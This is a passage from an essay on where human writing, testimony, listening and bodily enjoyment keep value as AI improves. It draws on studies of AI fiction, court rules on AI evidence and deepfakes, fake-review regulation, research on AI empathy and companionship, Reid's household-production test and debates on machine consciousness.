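For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors. They made a separate model for each author and left the passages it would have to imitate out of its training data.

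Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio R works out as:

R = (p / (1 - p))²

When the trained writers judged quality in the first round, R was 0.13. The square root of that is 0.36, so they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives these figures:

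| Who judged | What they judged | AI chosen, instructions only | AI chosen, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

In the first round, the trained writers could tell that something was wrong with the AI passages. Fine-tuning, at a median cost of $81 per author, gave GPT-4o more text but no lived experience, so more text supplied whatever the writers had found lacking. Part of the problem seems to have been habits such as clichés. Software for detecting AI writing flagged 97% of the first-round AI passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

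General readers preferred the AI's writing even in the first round, though they hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the need for lived experience than the table suggests. Vauhini Vara describes in The New Yorker how Chakrabarty trained a model on almost all of Han Kang's translated work but left out a scene from *The White Book* in which a mother begs her newborn baby not to die. A writer with no experience of such a death might not know what a mother would do, but the original author had already decided that, and the instructions told both humans and models what happened in each passage. The task also asked the human writers to imitate someone else's style, which is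 a poor way to show what they had learned from their own lives.

But the narrator of *The White Book* wasn't present for the baby's death either, because the baby was an older sibling who died within two hours of birth.

Larger comparisons have the same weakness. In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. It addressed sceptics who say that AI "lacks the kind of worldly experiences humans have" (quoted in Tures, *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI's text. But Claude had chosen the human passages and then written its own version of each. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects to this and adds that some of the human passages weren't especially good.

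The Beijing daily 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Villanova University in which 1,682 readers judged six short stories, three written by people and three that AI generated from those. Readers found the AI versions more absorbing, and dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that they couldn't tell which stories were AI-generated. With only three pairs of stories, one dull human story could account for much of the gap, however many readers took part. The experiment also didn't test what AI could write without human stories to start from.

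Side-by-side tests of short passages also suit AI particularly well, because preference training is practice for almost exactly this task.

None of these experiments grouped readers by what they had lived through, which would be the obvious way to test whether readers can tell when a writer lacks experience of the subject. A retired nurse might notice something unrealistic in a hospital scene that a trained novelist admired. The claim that readers can tell has failed for general readers and short texts, but it remains open for readers who know the subject.

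### Where people still write better

Human writers still have their clearest lead over AI in literary fiction judged by experts. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI fiction is shallow and narrow. It describes a 2024 study in which professional writers assessed stories against a set of creativity tests, and AI stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as stories by successful authors. It also describes a 2025 study in which AI models kept reusing elements of the same plots, while human plots were rarely repeated.

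*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) helps explain why some studies favour AI and others don't. It analysed 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 people, including critics, students and ordinary readers. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, paid more attention to how a story developed its themes and varied its rhetoric and mood. A study that recruits the first group will tend to make AI look better than one that recruits the second.

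Humans may also keep an advantage in essays with a strong personal voice. Mastroianni occasionally tests whether the leading models can write his posts, and reports that the results resemble his writing but are much worse. He may be biased, since he is judging a potential replacement for himself, but three other writers he cites also think AI writes badly.

People probably also have an advantage in writing long books. Chakrabarty and colleagues said the models of the time couldn't keep plot, theme and quality consistent over thousands of words without human help, but they expected this to change.

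None of these leads looks secure. The creativity tests are from 2024, and the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues used are also about two years old. In their experiment, the experts' preference for human prose disappeared after the models received some inexpensive training. The repeated plots are better evidence of a lasting problem, but they probably come from the way engineers train models. Even a writer with a very sheltered life can think of an unusual plot. Read suggests that some of the gap could persist because customers want smooth cover letters and book reports, so there is little profit in teaching a model to write thorny prose.

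### A work and a record of a life

In 1995 a Swiss musician using the name Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, a memoir of surviving Nazi camps as a small child. It won several prizes. By 1999 a journalist and a historian had shown that he had spent the war in Switzerland and that the memories were false. Many readers had found the book deeply moving and hadn't noticed that he had not lived through the events it described.

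The exposure didn't change the text, but it made the book worthless as a record of what had happened to a child in the camps, and its German publisher withdrew it. People can still reasonably disagree about whether it is good as a piece of writing.

Arguments about AI and art often confuse whether a work is good with whether it records its maker's own experience. Someone who reads a war poem to learn what a particular soldier went through needs that soldier to have written it, but the poet may not need to have fought for the poem to be good. Stephen Crane, for example, was born after the American Civil War ended, yet he wrote a fine novel about it, *The Red Badge of Courage*.

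If AI eventually writes novels that nobody can tell from the best human ones, including prize judges and people who lived through the events described, then the quality of art would not depend on its maker having lived. A human novel would still be a record of what one person noticed and cared about. Hofstadter thought of music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", and a listener who wants a message wants somebody to have sent it. Experiments on how people value human origin could measure how many listeners feel this way and what they would pay for it.

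People would also still have to live through new things and describe them before AI could draw on their accounts. For example, hardly anyone had written about watching a parent's funeral on a laptop before 2020. But a few good descriptions might be enough for every model, and they needn't come from professional writers.

The writer also benefits from the work. A widower who spends the winter writing a poem about his wife spends that time thinking about her. A model could give him a better poem in seconds, but that wouldn't occupy him through the winter as writing his own would.

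## Testimony, and being listened to by a person

Finding out what happened on the night of a flood requires a source that was there. That used to mean a person, since even a photograph needed someone to take it. Now river gauges, doorbell cameras and drones can record the flood by themselves, and a language model can turn their data into a readable account. If witnesses only supplied new observations, sensors would gradually replace them.

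Witnesses also have standing, meaning that others are entitled to take their word for what happened and to blame them if it is false. It is much less clear that better sensors would ever have this standing.

### What a witness adds to a recording

Suppose a van hits a cyclist at a crossroads. A traffic camera's log shows that the van crossed the line 1.8 seconds after the light turned red, and a woman waiting for a bus saw it happen. The log is the better source for the colour of the light, because people misremember. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to well over half of the American convictions that DNA tests later overturned.

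But the camera was pointed at number plates, while the woman was watching the driver because he was shouting into a phone. She chose what to watch, and nobody had to predict that it would matter. In court she vouches for her account under oath. Lawyers can ask how far away she was standing and whether she knows the cyclist, and if she lies she can go to prison. An engineer can check the camera for faults, but a court can't hold it responsible for what it recorded.

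In his 1957 article *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice compared two ways of letting Mr X know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X: showing him a photograph of it and drawing him a picture. The photograph would have the same effect if Mr X came across it by accident, but the drawing wouldn't, because he would have no reason to think it was more than a doodle. Richard Moran applied this kind of difference to testimony in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). A thermometer gives you evidence, but a person who tells you something also offers an assurance and accepts responsibility for its truth.

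Generative AI makes photographs more like drawings, because a photograph may now show something that never happened. Someone who comes across one by accident has to know who vouches for it before trusting it. This might make human witnesses more valuable, though few American judges have faced the problem so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a dispute over deepfake evidence.

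The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a rule on deepfakes for the US federal courts, which it is holding in reserve. Anyone who alleges a fake would first have to produce some evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. The drafters think one knowledgeable witness ordinarily wouldn't be enough, because she might sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing. Under this rule, a witness couldn't always authenticate a doubtful video, but the woman at the bus stop could still describe the crash without one.

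A robot reporter would come closer to being a witness than a traffic camera does. Suppose a news agency sends a drone over a flooded town, and an AI model decides where to point the camera, writes the story and answers readers' questions. The model may make up some of its answers, but people do that too, and readers could check the answers against the footage. The model has no savings or career at stake if the story is wrong, but the agency has plenty to lose and can vouch for the story as newspapers vouch for their reporters' work.

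A drone's reporting is enough for most of what people want from flood coverage, such as which roads are open and how high the water will rise. But a reader who wants to know what the night was like for the neighbour on the roof needs her account, because the drone was never in danger of drowning. The drone can record that account, but she is still the witness.

### A hotel review by AI

A language model can write "I loved this hotel" without having any sensors. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, limits how businesses can use such a sentence. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), businesses may not create, buy, sell or spread reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they had any experience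 of the product, or what that experience was like. A hotel that posts the model's sentence under an invented guest's name misrepresents all three. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

The rule requires reviewers to have had the experience, but it doesn't seem to matter who chose the words. A guest who stayed two nights and asked a model to tidy up her notes has misrepresented nothing. She needn't have paid for the room, since the FTC defines a consumer as anyone who bought, used or otherwise had experience with the product. A hotel could presumably publish an AI summary of four hundred guests' reviews, provided it described the summary honestly.

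While the FTC was drafting the rule, a research centre asked it to extend its definition of testimonials to "non-natural persons", with businesses and public bodies in mind. The FTC declined. Under the rule, the person giving a testimonial is therefore an individual human being, though nobody seems to have been considering AI.

Enforcement has been light. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports only one case in which the FTC had alleged a violation by December 2025, and ten warning letters that month. On the day it announced the letters, the FTC cancelled its 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI tool wrote reviews containing details the user hadn't supplied. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. The complaint didn't allege that any of Rytr's reviews had appeared online, and the FTC's current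 leaders concluded that the company had broken no law by offering the tool. That leaves the businesses that post false reviews as the main target, and they are much harder to find than one software company.

A robot that spent a night in a hotel could truthfully report that the bed was 190 centimetres long and that the lift was audible at three in the morning. Many travellers would find this more useful than hearing that somebody loved the place. But "I loved this hotel" is also useful, because the guest who wrote it has a body and sleeping habits much like the reader's.

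### Machine evidence in court

Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning second-hand statements offered as proof, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules doubts that the hearsay rule can cover AI output, since "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". The committee compares AI output to an expert's opinion, which raises mainly the question of whether the method works. Federal Rule 702 requires experts to rely on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case.

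A party could avoid these requirements by having a technician run an AI program and submit the output. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that output to the same standards as expert testimony. The law firm Proskauer cites the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed something.

The rule is not in force and may never be. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the version published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "basic scientific instruments". That exception might well have covered the traffic camera's clock. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It narrowed its draft to artificial intelligence and added a requirement that the party offering the evidence ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed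 FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By the autumn, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Under the revised draft, AI evidence would usually reach a jury with a person who could answer questions about it. Many American courts treat tracking dogs similarly, with the handler testifying about the dog's training and record.

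The expert's role depends partly on what AI can do. In exceptional cases, the draft would accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Some commenters on the first version thought AI might eventually validate itself, making an expert unnecessary. The committee also worried that jurors would struggle to judge how much weight to give something nobody can cross-examine. Better software wouldn't necessarily remove that worry, because a very reliable system can still be wrong in the case at hand.

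### Speaking for the dead

An Arizona court recently had to decide whether an AI video could speak for a dead man. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a red light. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years listing what she would say at the sentencing, but then couldn't write it. NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* reports that she kept hearing what her brother would have said, and decided to make an AI video of him saying it.

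In the video, Pelkey's likeness forgave his killer. Judge Todd Lang said, "I love that AI," and felt that the forgiveness was genuine, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He then imposed a sentence a year longer than prosecutors had requested.

In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court accepted the genuine recordings in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from Pelkey. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state and the family had argued that the video clearly credited Wales as its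 maker. The court held that this disclosure didn't solve the problem.

Wales had her own standing to address the court. She could have said that she thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, and the judge would have heard a sister's opinion. An actor made up to look like Pelkey would have caused the same trouble as the video, so the ruling depends more on who was speaking than on the technology. The judge knew that he was watching AI and still took the words as an expression of Pelkey's heart, which is a warning that labeling a video as AI may not stop viewers from attributing its words to the person it shows.

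### A survivor's account in summary

An AI summary can also misrepresent a witness by leaving something out. Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarise testimony from Holocaust survivors and discussed the results in *Fragments, Not Prompts* (2025), an essay in the journal Rethinking History. One account came from Luisa D., who fled into the Polish forests in 1942 at the age of seven. When she was desperately thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and wet Luisa's lips with the blood. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories* reports that ChatGPT's summary left this out.

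According to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, Burzlaff concludes that AI systems summarise but do not listen, and that they cope badly with contradictions. The omission is terrible, but it is a mistake about what matters that a careless student might also make. One example can't show how often models do this, or whether people would do better with the same word limit. A newer model might keep the detail, as might the same model if told to preserve physical details, so this part of Burzlaff's case depends on how capable the models are.

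Even with a perfect summary, readers would be relying on Luisa D.'s word. The same would be true of a summary by Burzlaff, who wasn't in the forest either. But a historian can be answerable for what he selects. If he leaves out the mother's finger, colleagues can criticise him in print and the survivor's family can ask him why. Richardson-Walden, a researcher quoted in Computer Weekly, objects to any summary of events that took six years and affected many countries, but that objection applies equally to school textbooks.

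Another way to preserve testimony is to let people question a recording. In 2017, visitors to the Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York could question a virtual presentation of the survivor Eva Schloss, pictured in The Times of Israel's *Resurrection or distortion?*. The installation plays answers that survivors gave on film, so the words are their own, which was not true of Pelkey's. But it has answers only to questions that interviewers asked during filming.

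### Giving machines standing

Society could give machines more standing than they have now. British courts already convict speeding drivers on readings from approved cameras, even when no one was watching the car. A law could make the owner of a robot reporter liable for its accounts, even though only the robot was at the scene. The owner would have to keep tamper-proof logs, allow outside audits and pay compensation for false reports.

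A human witness was present at the event and accepts responsibility for the report, but when the fact reported is a number plate, it hardly matters if these two roles are separated. The camera that recorded the plate doesn't need to feel guilty if its clock is wrong. Perjury laws work mainly by giving people a reason to tell the truth, and a company that would lose millions over a false report has a reason to keep its robots accurate. People's standing to report facts that anyone could have observed seems to rest largely on convention, which may well change as machines build up a good record.

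Standing to speak about one's own experience is harder to transfer. A recording can show what a surgeon told a patient before she signed the consent form, but not whether she felt pressured. An expert might infer that from her voice, and might even be right when her own memory is wrong, but he still couldn't speak for her. A legislature could let robots sign hotel reviews, but it couldn't give a robot the experience of loving a hotel. If robots turn out to have feelings, they will be able to testify to their own.

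### The wish for a listener

People also give testimony for their own sake. A man just home from hospital tells his brother about his operation. The brother has already heard most of it from the surgeon, but the man wants somebody to know what he went through.

The economist Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy (understanding what another person feels) from affective empathy (feeling it too). He argues that AI systems already outperform people at cognitive empathy in many cases, but have made no progress on affective empathy and won't until somebody builds a conscious machine. If a dying woman wants someone to share her suffering, more accurate descriptions of it won't help.

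Affective empathy may not be what the patient wants, though. A nurse who felt every patient's fear would soon be unable to help any of them. A good nurse cares about her patients, which means she wants them to be comfortable and acts on that, and she can do this without being frightened herself. Caring is different from both kinds of empathy, and it is equally unclear whether a machine without feelings could do it.

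According to Wei, the time a person spends listening to you counts "because their time runs out", whatever they feel while listening. If the brother listens for an hour, he can't spend that hour with his children. An AI service can hold a million conversations at once, so a user who gets an hour of its attention hasn't been chosen over anybody.

Finite time can't be the whole explanation. A colleague who nods along while reading his phone is also spending finite time, but the person talking to him doesn't feel listened to. Even if the brother were immortal, he would still have chosen to come when he could have spent the evening elsewhere, and that choice may matter more than his mortality. On either explanation, a more capable AI wouldn't become a substitute just by giving wiser replies.

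### Identical replies with different labels

If people want to know that another person is listening, the same words should mean more to them when they believe a human wrote them. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations and received AI-generated supportive replies, some of which the researchers attributed to humans.

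People rated replies presented as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The gap came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, which fits Susskind's distinction rather well. People who suspected the human had used AI gave lower ratings. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

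No human wrote these replies, so the benefit came from the false belief that one had. A company that passed off its chatbot as a person could get the same benefit until its customers found out. The preference protects human listeners only if people can tell whether a person or an AI is replying.

An AI label doesn't always outweigh the quality of a reply. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared messages by people and by AI in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024). The AI messages made recipients feel more heard, although labelling a message as AI reduced that feeling. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues had 556 people judge replies to someone else's experiences. The participants rated AI as more compassionate than trained crisis responders, even when they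 knew which replies came from AI. But they weren't looking for comfort themselves, which makes it easier to judge a reply on its quality alone.

*People Choose to Receive Human Empathy Despite Rating AI Empathy Higher*, a paper by Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht, describes a similar split. A man can think that a chatbot writes kinder messages than his brother does and still want to hear from his brother, without contradicting himself.

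### Young people and AI companions

Outside experiments, many young people confide in AI anyway. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

A lack of friends doesn't explain why most of them used AI. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% were all among the 33% who used AI companions, at least 26 of those 33 percentage points, or nearly four in five companion users, would be people with such a friendship.

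These figures don't contradict the experiments, which kept the words the same and changed only the label. In ordinary life, a chatbot differs from a friend in many other ways. It is available at three in the morning, costs little or nothing, and won't mention the conversation at school. A teenager may value a friend's attention more and still use the chatbot more often. But the survey shows that a preference for human listeners doesn't stop people from turning to AI, even for companionship, where Susskind's argument should be strongest.

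Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. AI may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to try it. Experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, support the second explanation, at least in the short run. Talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and feeling heard helped to explain why. The longest study lasted a week. To find out what happens over a whole adolescence, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers for years and see whether they kept their friends and still confided in them.

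## Bodily enjoyment and whether it can be delegated

Whether a teenager confides in a friend or a chatbot, only the teenager feels the relief afterwards. Bodily pleasures work the same way. Someone else can run a bath, but only the person in it gets warm. Household economists had a test for whether an activity can be delegated long before AI became a concern.

### Margaret Reid's test

In the 1930s, when economists mostly studied things with a price, the Canadian economist Margaret Reid wanted to study the work that families did for themselves. To distinguish this work from other household activities, she proposed in *Economics of Household Production* (1934) that an activity is productive if it "might be delegated to a paid worker". Ironmonger's *Household Production and the Household Economy* gives the standard example. Preparing a meal is work, even if nobody pays for it, but eating the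 meal is not.

Reid's wording doesn't specify what counts as successful delegation. Gershuny (2025), in *Time-use and economic activity*, adds that paying someone else to do the work mustn't deprive us of the consumption it was for. A family that hires a cook to make a stew can still eat it, but not if it also hires someone to eat the stew. Gershuny defines consumption as the effects of an activity that "penetrate the boundary of the self" to satisfy a want, as when food enters through the mouth or music through the ears.

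Reid was thinking of human workers, but Ironmonger extends her test to equipment. An activity also counts as production if a household could get the same result by renting a machine or a building. People can rent robots and AI models, so the extended test covers them too. However capable AI becomes, it can't take over an activity that fails this test.

An activity that fails the test isn't always a privilege. Ironmonger points out that piano lessons fail it, since nobody learns the piano by paying someone else to take them. Having a tooth pulled also fails it.

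### Cooking, exercise, dancing and sex

Whether an activity can be delegated often depends on what someone wants from it. *生産境界再考* (作間, 2010), a Japanese paper on what economists should count as production, gives the example of walking a dog. An owner who only wants the dog to get exercise can hire a dog walker, but one who wants to spend time with the dog has to go herself.

Cooking is work by Reid's test, but someone who likes cooking gives up a pleasure by hiring a cook. In the 1970s and 1980s, University of Michigan researchers asked people to rate how much they enjoyed their daily activities, from zero to ten. According to the National Academies, people gave high ratings to activities with children and to paid work, and low ratings to housework. So people get a lot of enjoyment from activities that a machine might do instead. A carpenter who loses his job to a machine can still make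 chairs for pleasure, but he will no longer be paid for it and will have to buy the wood himself.

Food and Wine Aesthetics' *The Food Revolution in the Age of the Algorithm* argues that food resists AI because people still make it by hand and AI "has no mouth". This conflates cooking with eating. People need a mouth to eat, but a machine could do the manual work of cooking without one, although it may need a person to check the seasoning.

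Failing Reid's test protects an activity from machines only if people want the activity itself, and not just its results. Exercise fails the test. The United Nations' *The Production Account*, a draft chapter of the rules that countries use to calculate national income, lists exercise with eating, drinking and sleeping as something one person can't employ another to do, and adds that "Paying someone else to take exercise is no way to keep fit." But if a pill kept people's hearts and muscles in good condition, people who like running would still run, while those who hate the treadmill would stop using it without delegating their exercise to anyone.

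Dancing can be work or consumption, and sometimes it is work for one partner and consumption for the other. In American dance halls of the 1920s and 1930s, men bought tickets, typically for ten cents, to dance with women employed there. Another woman could have done the employee's job, and perhaps one day a robot could, but if the customer had sent someone to dance in his place, that person would have had the enjoyment he paid for.

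The same distinction applies to sex. The United Nations counts prostitution as productive, even where it is illegal, because one person provides the service to another. But the client can't pay anyone to have the pleasure for him. 作間 recounts that the Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed, probably as a joke, that national income should include the "matrimonial services" of husbands and wives, since prostitutes could provide them instead.

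Reid would have disagreed with Gini. She excluded activities that people want from a particular person because of their relationship, such as those between spouses, siblings or friends. For most couples, a stranger with the same skills wouldn't give the same result. The spouse's part can't be delegated as long as the partner prefers that spouse, but preferences can change. Neither partner can delegate their own pleasure, whatever anyone prefers.

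Customs also affect what people think they can delegate. Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects that Reid's test judges unpaid work by the standards of the market and so helps to marginalise it. This matters when economists decide which of a mother's tasks to count. Many families used to hire wet nurses, for example, though breastfeeding may look impossible to delegate. Enjoyment doesn't depend on custom in this way, since no society has found a way to delegate the feeling of pleasure.

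### Why nobody pays for enjoyment alone

The same test shows why people cannot sell enjoyment itself. The economist Peter Hill, whose reasoning the United Nations adopted, argued that people can trade a service only if one of them can provide it to another. Otherwise, as 作間 explains, it can have no price, market or industry. A swimmer's pleasure in a lake does nothing for the people on the shore, so they have no reason to pay her for it.

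Businesses such as restaurants sell things that usually cause pleasure, rather than the pleasure itself. Hill said something similar about doctors, who provide treatment but can't provide health. A customer who has just had bad news may get no pleasure from an excellent restaurant dinner, but he still has to pay for it.

People sometimes spend money on someone else's enjoyment. A grandmother buys her grandson an ice cream because she wants him to enjoy it, and a robot that loved ice cream would be no substitute for him. The boy has an advantage over the robot, but it brings him ice cream rather than income, because the money goes to the shop.

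### Letting others enjoy on one's behalf

The Austrian philosopher Robert Pfaller thinks people delegate enjoyment quite often. In 1996 he named this interpassivity, in reply to artists and media theorists who assumed that audiences wanted to take part in everything. *Interpassivity* (Swales, 2026) describes his examples. An academic photocopies a library book, returns it, and feels as satisfied as if he had read it. The owner of a video recorder is content to have recorded films he never watches. Pfaller also borrows an example from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who said television comedies with recorded laughter laugh for the viewers.

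The academic knows that a photocopier can't read. Pfaller explains the academic's satisfaction as "double delegation". The academic leaves the reading to the machine, whose light moves down each page much as a reader's eyes would. He also leaves it to an imaginary observer, naive enough to be fooled, to believe that this counts as reading. Pfaller compares this to voodoo, in which sticking a pin in a doll stands in for killing someone.

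Even if this explanation is right, the academic feels the satisfaction, not the photocopier. He has exchanged the pleasure of reading the book for the much quicker pleasure of having dealt with it. Recorded laughter likewise replaces a noise that viewers might have made, but any amusement they feel is their own.

Pfaller could reply that what a person feels doesn't matter. In his view, someone who watches a comedy in silence has still laughed in an objective sense, just as a Tibetan prayer wheel prays for its owner while he thinks about something else. This works for prayer because the rules of a religion can define what counts as praying. It can't work for eating or drinking. A man who asks his friends to have a drink for him may enjoy being remembered, but the alcohol has no effect on his body.

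Swales discusses another of Pfaller's examples, people who wear trainers but play no sport. They may enjoy looking sporty, but they won't feel a runner's pleasant tiredness. Swales also notes that Pfaller doesn't count every vicarious pleasure as interpassive. A father who enjoys watching his daughter eat cake has his own pleasure, separate from hers, so he isn't a counterexample either.

People may not bother to enjoy what only they can enjoy, a problem that Pfaller raises and Reid's test doesn't cover. Pfaller thinks many people find direct enjoyment hard to bear. A simpler explanation is that enjoying things takes time and attention, and having a film saved for later feels nearly as good as watching it. Swales sees the same pattern in streaming services that play programmes nobody may be watching. AI could make enjoyment even easier to skip, since an assistant could watch a whole series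 and send its owner a summary, which might satisfy him. He would then enjoy less, even though AI had not taken over his enjoyment.

### Whether machines could feel pleasure

The claims "nobody can enjoy my dinner for me" and "only living bodies can enjoy" need different evidence. The first doesn't depend on what machines can feel. Reid's paid worker was human and could enjoy a stew, but that couldn't replace the enjoyment of the family who had ordered it.

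The claim holds even for people who seem to share sensations. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head, with a connection between their brains, and each seems to sense some of what the other tastes. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. Their family noticed Tatiana trying to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it, so Tatiana apparently got the taste without the enjoyment.

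The claim that only living bodies can feel enjoyment depends on what consciousness requires, which scientists and philosophers still dispute. Stewart argues that feeling requires a central nervous system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a more cautious biological view in 2025, arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so today's kinds of AI are unlikely to become conscious just by becoming more intelligent. He thinks consciousness would be more plausible in machines much more like brains or living things.

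Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues work from the opposite assumption, that the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness on any hardware. They take features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to many parts of a system, and check whether AI systems have them. In 2023 they concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one. That conclusion could change as models improve. They set out the method again in 2025.

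Others doubt that anyone can tell whether an AI feels anything. The philosopher Tom McClelland argued in 2025 that we have no good evidence either way about artificial consciousness and may never get any. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, warns that chatbots learn from human writing and so imitate the behaviour we would normally take as a sign of feeling. A model calling a peach delicious is therefore very little evidence of whether it feels anything. Birch also thinks, however, that an AI might have some form of consciousness quite unlike ours.

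Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough for pleasure, because a machine might be aware of colours and sounds without liking or disliking any of them. In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues tried to detect likes and dislikes in language models by having them play a game for points in which some choices came with a stated amount of pleasure or pain. Several models, including GPT-4o, gave up points once the stated amount was large enough. Hermit crabs make a similar trade when they put up with stronger electric shocks to keep a better shell, and biologists treat this as some evidence that they feel pain. The trade is weaker evidence in language models, which may have learned it from the many descriptions of pain in their training text.

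Bodily pleasure gives the biological view some extra support. Around 1970 the physiologist Michel Cabanac found that sugar water tasted pleasant to hungry people but unpleasant once they had swallowed enough of it. If the pleasure of eating reflects what a body needs, a language model lacks the needs that such pleasure would reflect. Engineers could give a robot needs, such as charging its battery, and internal states that tracked them. People who think computation is enough might accept those states as a simple kind of pleasure, while Seth would probably want to know whether the robot was alive.

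### People who are paid to eat

Some people earn money by eating, drinking or having a good time. This is consistent with Reid's test, because their customers are buying something another person could provide.

In a Japanese host club, customers pay for drinks and the company of a host who seems to be enjoying himself. His enjoyment probably helps, but a host who hides his boredom well will keep his job. A restaurant critic's pleasure is useful to readers as evidence about the food. If she lost interest in eating but still described and judged dishes as accurately, her editor would have no reason to replace her.

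In mukbang, a genre that spread from South Korea in the 2010s, people eat enormous meals on camera while talking to their viewers. Viewers of video game streams similarly watch somebody else play. An essay in The Philosophical Salon treats this as a new stage of Pfaller's delegated enjoyment, in which the streamer also has to produce reactions for the audience. Performers who earn money from their reactions have a reason to exaggerate them, and viewers can't check those reactions by tasting the food themselves.

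Eating videos are easier for AI to copy than they look. AI-generated clips of people biting into glass fruit and glowing lava spread widely in 2025, though nobody could have believed that those people were enjoying a meal. Viewers who want to keep a particular person company over dinner might object to an AI-generated substitute, but those who mainly like the crunching may not care.

Tasting panels come closest to being paid for enjoyment itself. But a food company that pays people to try a new yoghurt is buying information about whether they like it, and it would stop paying them if it could get that information more cheaply from a machine.

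### Whether instruments can replace tasters

A machine-learning researcher who works on food doubts that this will happen. *The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste* argues that AI can't learn to design delicious food the way it might learn to design a drug. In many life sciences, researchers shrink a problem, run thousands of tiny experiments and measure the results. That doesn't work for food, because shrinking it changes how it feels to eat. A sliver of steak a millimetre thick doesn't feel like steak in the mouth, and eating a slice of apple is quite different from biting into a whole one.

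The researcher also argues that no instrument usefully measures flavour or texture. The standard machine for texture squashes food twice and records the force as two peaks. Food scientists calculate "chewiness", "springiness" and so on from the shape of the peaks, but the researcher has compared these figures with people's descriptions and found that hardly any match. The exceptions are hardness, the thickness of liquids and the crispness of dry foods. Instruments can also roughly measure acidity, though other ingredients affect how sour the food tastes.

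Another problem with flavour is that ingredients change one another. Fish sauce tastes very different in beer and in a Thai curry. People's expectations matter too. They like a smell when it is labelled parmesan but hate it when it is labelled vomit. They also find coffee more bitter in a white mug than in a clear glass, an effect that a sensor in the coffee would not detect.

Published results support part of this argument. In 2024 Skyler St. Pierre, Ellen Kuhl and colleagues at Stanford tested eight real and plant-based meats, and machines ranked them by stiffness much as human tasters did. The correlation between the rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That fits the researcher's exception for hardness, but the correlation doesn't measure whether the tasters liked the food.

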